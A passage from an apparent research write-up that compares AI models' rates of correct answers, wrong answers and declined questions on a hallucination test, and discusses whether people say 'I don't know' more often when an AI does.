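| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | about 47% | about 20% | about 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

The May figures come from CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), which compiles the test's results, and the autumn figures come from Artificial Analysis itself. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.7. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it declined at most about one in seven, while Opus 4.7 declined around three in five. GPT-5.5 also declined none of the six film questions.

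Newer models don't necessarily decline to answer more often. Claude Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly than Opus 4.7 but gave about as many wrong answers, because it declined less often. Models can decline often, though. In spring 2026, the most cautious model on Artificial Analysis' list, a version of Grok 4.20, gave wrong answers to only 17% of the questions it didn't get right.

Study 1a provides a hint that people might say "I don't know" more often if the AI did. The live AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. If participants who got no response declined to answer as often as those in the baseline condition, these failures would have added about 3 points to the suspension rate. The rate in the AI condition was 6.4% in Study 1a, compared with 2.6% in Study 1b, where every request brought an answer. This difference is what we would expect if people could still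 say "I don't know" and did so when the AI gave no answer. However, the two experiments used different people, and a failed request isn't the same as an AI that admits ignorance.
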